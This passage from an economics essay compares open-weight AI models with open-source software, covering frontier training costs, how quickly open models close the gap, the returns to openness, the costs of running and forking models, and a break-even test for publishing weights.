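OpenRouter's figures also leave out most of the ways people use AI. They omit people who run Gemma on a laptop or Granite in a company's own data centre, which makes open models look less popular than they are. They also omit ChatGPT's subscribers and the large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes closed models look less popular. Demirer and colleagues confirmed many of their findings with Microsoft's records, but those cover only Microsoft's cloud customers, and Microsoft had a close relationship with OpenAI. The share of tokens on OpenRouter is a fair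 guide to what software developers choose when switching is easy, but it can't show how much of all AI use depends on open weights.

### Why value to users does not pay the developer

A large estimate of free software's value does not mean that its developers could have collected that much money. Ann Schlemmer, who runs the database support company Percona, told The Stack that open-source developers could not have earned the trillions by charging for their work. Without free code to build on, she argued, they would have spent their time rewriting what already existed. In the example of the 1,000 companies, users gain $10.7 million from a program that cost $50,000 to write. If the program is free, its author receives none of that gain, however large it is.

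With models, the users' savings are partly the developers' lost income. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model and sells access to it for $1 billion, of which $100 million pays for inference. Its profit is $400 million. If it had published the weights and competition had pushed the price down to the cost of inference, customers would have paid $100 million for the same use and saved $900 million. The developer would have lost the $500 million it spent on training unless it earned money another way.

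Lower prices would attract some new customers, but probably not enough to offset the price cut. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 10%, it sells only slightly more than 10% more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes. Much of that extra use may simply move from other hosts of the same model. A developer that has given its model away earns nothing from the new customers other hosts serve.

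The $900 million does mean that the customers could together pay for the training and still be $400 million better off. But no single customer has a reason to pay, as with the review of OpenSSL's code.

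## How training a frontier model differs from writing software

Companies found ways to earn a return on Linux and OpenSSL, even though users had no more reason to pay for them than for a free model. A frontier model is harder to fund this way because it costs far more to build than most software and newer models soon replace it. Its developer also can't simply merge outsiders' improvements into it. Users need expensive chips even when the weights are free, and anyone who wants to build a successor has to pay for another training run.

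### What a frontier model costs

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. Developers rarely publish such figures, so later runs may well have cost more.

Epoch AI also estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion. But known runs have fallen behind this trend. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive known run grew only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised it more than fiftyfold.

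The final run is also the smaller part of what developers spend on computing power for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
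|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run, but they are in line with Ai2's estimate that exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort. OpenAI's $5 billion is more than the $4.15 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it would cost to rewrite all the most widely used open-source code once.

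Salaries are an additional cost. An earlier study by Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff.

Spending has grown quickly since. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, about 42% of its expenses, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure includes running models for customers.

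### Why one payer must commit the money at once

Linux grew from a few tens of thousands of lines because each contributor could pay for one piece and use it straight away. The 225 employers that contributed to version 7.0 of the kernel didn't have to agree on a total budget first.

A training run can't be spread out the way writing software can. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do that in a little over 100 days. A sponsor with 1,000 chips would need 28 years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The chips also have to exchange data constantly, so it's hard to combine small clusters that belong to different sponsors.

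The sponsor must reserve chips, choose the data and design the model before knowing how good it will be. Meta took this risk with Behemoth, which it trained but never released.

Several companies could split the cost of a training run, but they would have to agree before it started, and each would be tempted to stay out and use the finished model for free.

### How soon newer models catch up

Once a model is finished, its developer has little time to earn back the cost. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on a combined index of tests, according to Epoch AI. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo about six.

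How far open models lag behind depends on what people measure. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, estimated eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Public tests may understate the gap, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

These gaps limit how long a closed developer can charge for being ahead. Open models also compete with each other, and Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after only three months.

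The price customers pay for a given level of AI performance also falls quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

Suppose the profit a model earns also falls by 47% each quarter. Adding up all the quarters gives:

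*total profit = first quarter's profit ÷ 0.47*

Total profit is about 2.1 times the first quarter's profit, and 92% of it is earned within a year. A developer that spent $490 million would have to earn $230 million in the first quarter just to recover the cost of the final run. If profit fell only fivefold a year, the developer would still have to earn about $162 million in the first quarter.

Profit may fall more slowly than this, because cheaper models attract more use and old ones can still do easy work. Interconnects describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

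Software ages too, but its developers usually improve the existing program instead of starting again. Some OpenSSL customers pay for fixes to versions the project no longer maintains for the public. An AI developer can reuse its data, methods and code, but it usually has to pay for a new training run to keep up.

### What outsiders can give back

Chip companies improved PyTorch by submitting changes that Meta's engineers could test and merge. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), published by the legal site Lawfare, argues that nobody can contribute to an open-weight model in this way, because contributors need to predict what a change will do, which requires understanding and experimenting with the training data.

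Suppose one person fine-tunes a model on legal documents and another fine-tunes the same model on chemistry papers. Both have changed many of the same weights, so the developer can't combine their changes as it would combine two files of code. People sometimes average the weights of fine-tuned copies, but they can't be sure in advance that the result will keep both skills.

Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Alibaba can learn from these even though it can't merge them into Qwen.

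In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate the value of this indirect help. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each one every month. They also scored each model's openness out of 1 by averaging six marks, for its weights, licence, data and design, and for how easily others could fine-tune and run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.83 and DeepSeek-R1 0.42.

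Openness attracted developers to most models, but not to the strongest. Jamison and Yu estimate that replacing a custom licence with a permissive one, which adds 0.08 to a model's openness score, would raise the ratio of developers using a median-quality model to developers using none of the models by about 39%. For the best model in the sample, the same change would lower that ratio by 16%. They suggest this is because strong models need too much computing power for most people to adapt them on their own machines.

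They then assumed that each company had chosen the degree of openness that was best for it. If so, a little more openness would cost the company exactly as much as it brought in:

*cost of a little more openness = immediate benefit + later benefit*

The cost of releasing a model comes from rivals copying it and from lost sales. The immediate benefit comes from new users, who may, for example, buy related services. The later benefit is a better next model, which the company can build with users' data, bug reports and published methods. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefit covers less than half of the cost, so they conclude that companies release models mainly for the later benefit.

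Suppose the last step towards openness cost a company $10 million and immediately brought in $4 million. If the company chose well, it must have expected another $6 million later. But nobody observed that $6 million, and a company that misjudged the market, or published its model to attract researchers, might have made the same choice and never earned it.

Jamison and Yu did not observe the costs either. They picked the costs that best reproduced the companies' choices, using a calculation that left out later benefits. They then used those costs to show that immediate benefits alone were too small. When they tried other starting values for what each user is worth, the estimated costs changed enormously, but later benefits remained the larger part.

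They tested more directly whether a model's users help improve the next one. For every hundred additional developers building on a model, its successor scored 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. But the average model had only 24 such developers, which implies a gain of about 0.01. The estimate is only marginally significant, comes from 62 pairs of models, and may reflect that companies with popular models have more money for training.

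Jamison and Yu found a clear immediate benefit for only one major developer, Alibaba, which makes sense because it sells cloud computing. The study is useful evidence that immediate returns don't easily explain the other releases, but much weaker evidence that the later returns exist.

### When openness helps customers leave

Outsiders who adapt a model also learn how to work with it, which may make them reluctant to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu and colleagues, analyses this with a two-period economic model. In the first period, a developer sets a fee for using its AI model and decides how much to publish. A customer, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, adapts the AI model to its product. In the second period, a rival offers an alternative at a low fee.

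The customer's experience makes it cheaper to keep working with the first developer. But published tools and technical details also make it cheaper to adapt the rival's model. When both charge the same fee in the second period, the customer stays if:

*strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period*

The developer has three options. It can charge a high fee, publish everything and let the customer leave. It can keep the high fee but publish less, so that leaving is harder. Or it can charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even if the developer publishes more. As the customer learns more from a given amount of use, the developer's best choice can move from the first option to the second and then to the third, so openness first falls and then rises.

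Suppose a government requires full openness from a developer that has been charging the low fee. Because the developer can no longer keep the customer, it has no reason to keep the fee low and raises it. The customer may then use the model less, even though it has become easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if this early loss outweighs the benefit of easier switching later.

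The table applies their formulas to values from their illustrations, with a learning strength of 0.26. Total welfare is the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, in the model's own units.

| | Developer chooses openness | Government requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Use in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
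| Use in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The loss is about 3%. With these values, the trap appears only when learning strength is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the analysis covers. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if customers can apply their experience to a rival's model.

The theory also assumes that the developer controls the fee. This assumption fits a company that sells access to a closed model, or to an open one that few others host. If many hosts can sell access to the same weights, competition should prevent the jump in price. The trap is therefore a better argument against forcing closed developers to publish technical details than against releasing weights under a permissive licence.

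### What it costs to run a free model

A website owner who downloaded Apache could run it on a computer they already had, but few people have a computer that can run Kimi K3. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 18 of them to hold the weights alone.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that an H100 costs about $2 an hour. At that rate, 18 chips cost about $315,000 a year, even if nobody uses the model. At Moonshot's launch prices, the same money would buy about 53 billion input tokens and 10.5 billion output tokens. A company that needs less than that would do better to pay a host, which can spread the cost of its chips over many customers.

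Because running a large model costs money, open weights save most users less than free software does. But that cost also helps fund models. Almost everyone who uses a large model pays someone for computing, so Moonshot can ask the companies that host its models for a share of the revenue. The author of a free text editor has no such company to charge. Chip makers and cloud companies also have a reason to fund open models, because they sell the computing needed to run them.

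### Forks without successors

Nobel and colleagues also argue that nobody can truly fork a model released without its training data. They compare recovering the data from the weights to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

OpenTofu shows how much easier it is to fork software than to train a frontier model. Its backers committed at least 18 full-time developers, who could start from HashiCorp's code. If each developer cost $200,000 a year, 18 would cost $3.6 million a year. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would pay for those developers for 136 years.

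Developers who fork a model have options between fine-tuning it and starting again. They could continue training the old weights on new data, or train a new model on the old model's output. Both can cost much less than a frontier training run, but the old model's weaknesses may carry over, and the developers still have to pay for further training to keep up with new releases.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot built models that rivalled Meta's without Meta's training data, so Nobel and colleagues' further claim that developers need an existing model's training data to build powerful competitors is too strong. But all three companies paid for their own training, which supports the narrower point that downloading weights does not give anyone the means to produce the next generation of models.

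If Moonshot tightens its terms again, its users could fork the old version, but the fork would soon fall behind. Their best protection is therefore another company releasing an equally good model.

### The release test for a frontier run

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research and then $500 million on the final training run for a frontier model. The final run is 20% of the total, between the shares at Z.ai and MiniMax. Suppose also that publishing the weights costs the developer $300 million in profit on lost sales and gives rivals help worth $100 million.

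A company that needs the model for its own apps would spend the $2.5 billion anyway, so under the release test it should publish the weights if that adds more than $400 million to its profit on complements. A company that would train the model only to give it away must also recover the $2.5 billion, so release must add more than $2.9 billion. A third company may already have done the research for other products and need to pay only for the final run.

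| | Would train the model anyway | Would do the research anyway, but not the run | Would do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost that counts | $0 | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Lost sales and help to rivals | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Profit on complements needed | $400 million | $900 million | $2.9 billion |
| Extra sales needed at a 75% margin | $533 million | $1.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
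| Extra sales needed at a 25% margin | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $11.6 billion |

A company that doesn't sell access to its models, which is nearly true of Nvidia, wouldn't lose the $300 million in sales. It would still need $2.6 billion if it had no other use for the model.

The company also has little time to earn this money. Jamison and Yu observe that major new generations often arrive within six to nine months. A company that repeated the $2.9 billion effort every nine months would need about $3.9 billion a year in extra profit.

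It isn't always clear what a company would have done anyway. Suppose the company with its own apps could buy access to an equally good model for $1 billion, and training its own would cost $1.5 billion more. Zuckerberg's wish not to depend on a competitor might justify the difference. If it doesn't, the return from publishing has to cover that $1.5 billion as well.

### Falling costs and large sponsors

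Nobel and colleagues conclude that some, but not all, of open source's benefits will probably carry over to open weights. The best reply is that cost is becoming less of an obstacle for anyone willing to stay slightly behind the frontier, and that some sponsors can afford the remaining cost.

Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the leaders may spend less because it can avoid many failed experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' output, or learning that something is possible. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI on computing for research and development.

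If followers need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

A model that is some months behind the frontier can still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They contrasted this with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, which they said nobody had used for economically valuable work.

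Running costs should fall as well. If the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman measured continued, a company that needs $315,000 worth of chips to run Kimi K3 today could a year from now get the same performance for about $24,000, probably from a smaller model.

The largest sponsors could also afford much more than they spend now. The $2.9 billion in the example is about four days of Nvidia's profit at the rate of its October 2026 quarter. Nvidia would need $3.9 billion in extra sales to earn it back at a 75% margin, which is less than 1% of its annual revenue at that quarter's rate.

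This reply is convincing for models a few months behind the frontier. It is weaker at the frontier, where developers must run the experiments that followers can skip. If both parts of the building cost rose 3.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's trend for training costs, a company that trained the model only to give it away would need more than $9.1 billion in extra profit on complements. A company that would train the model anyway would still need only $400 million, as long as its lost sales and the help to its rivals did not also grow.
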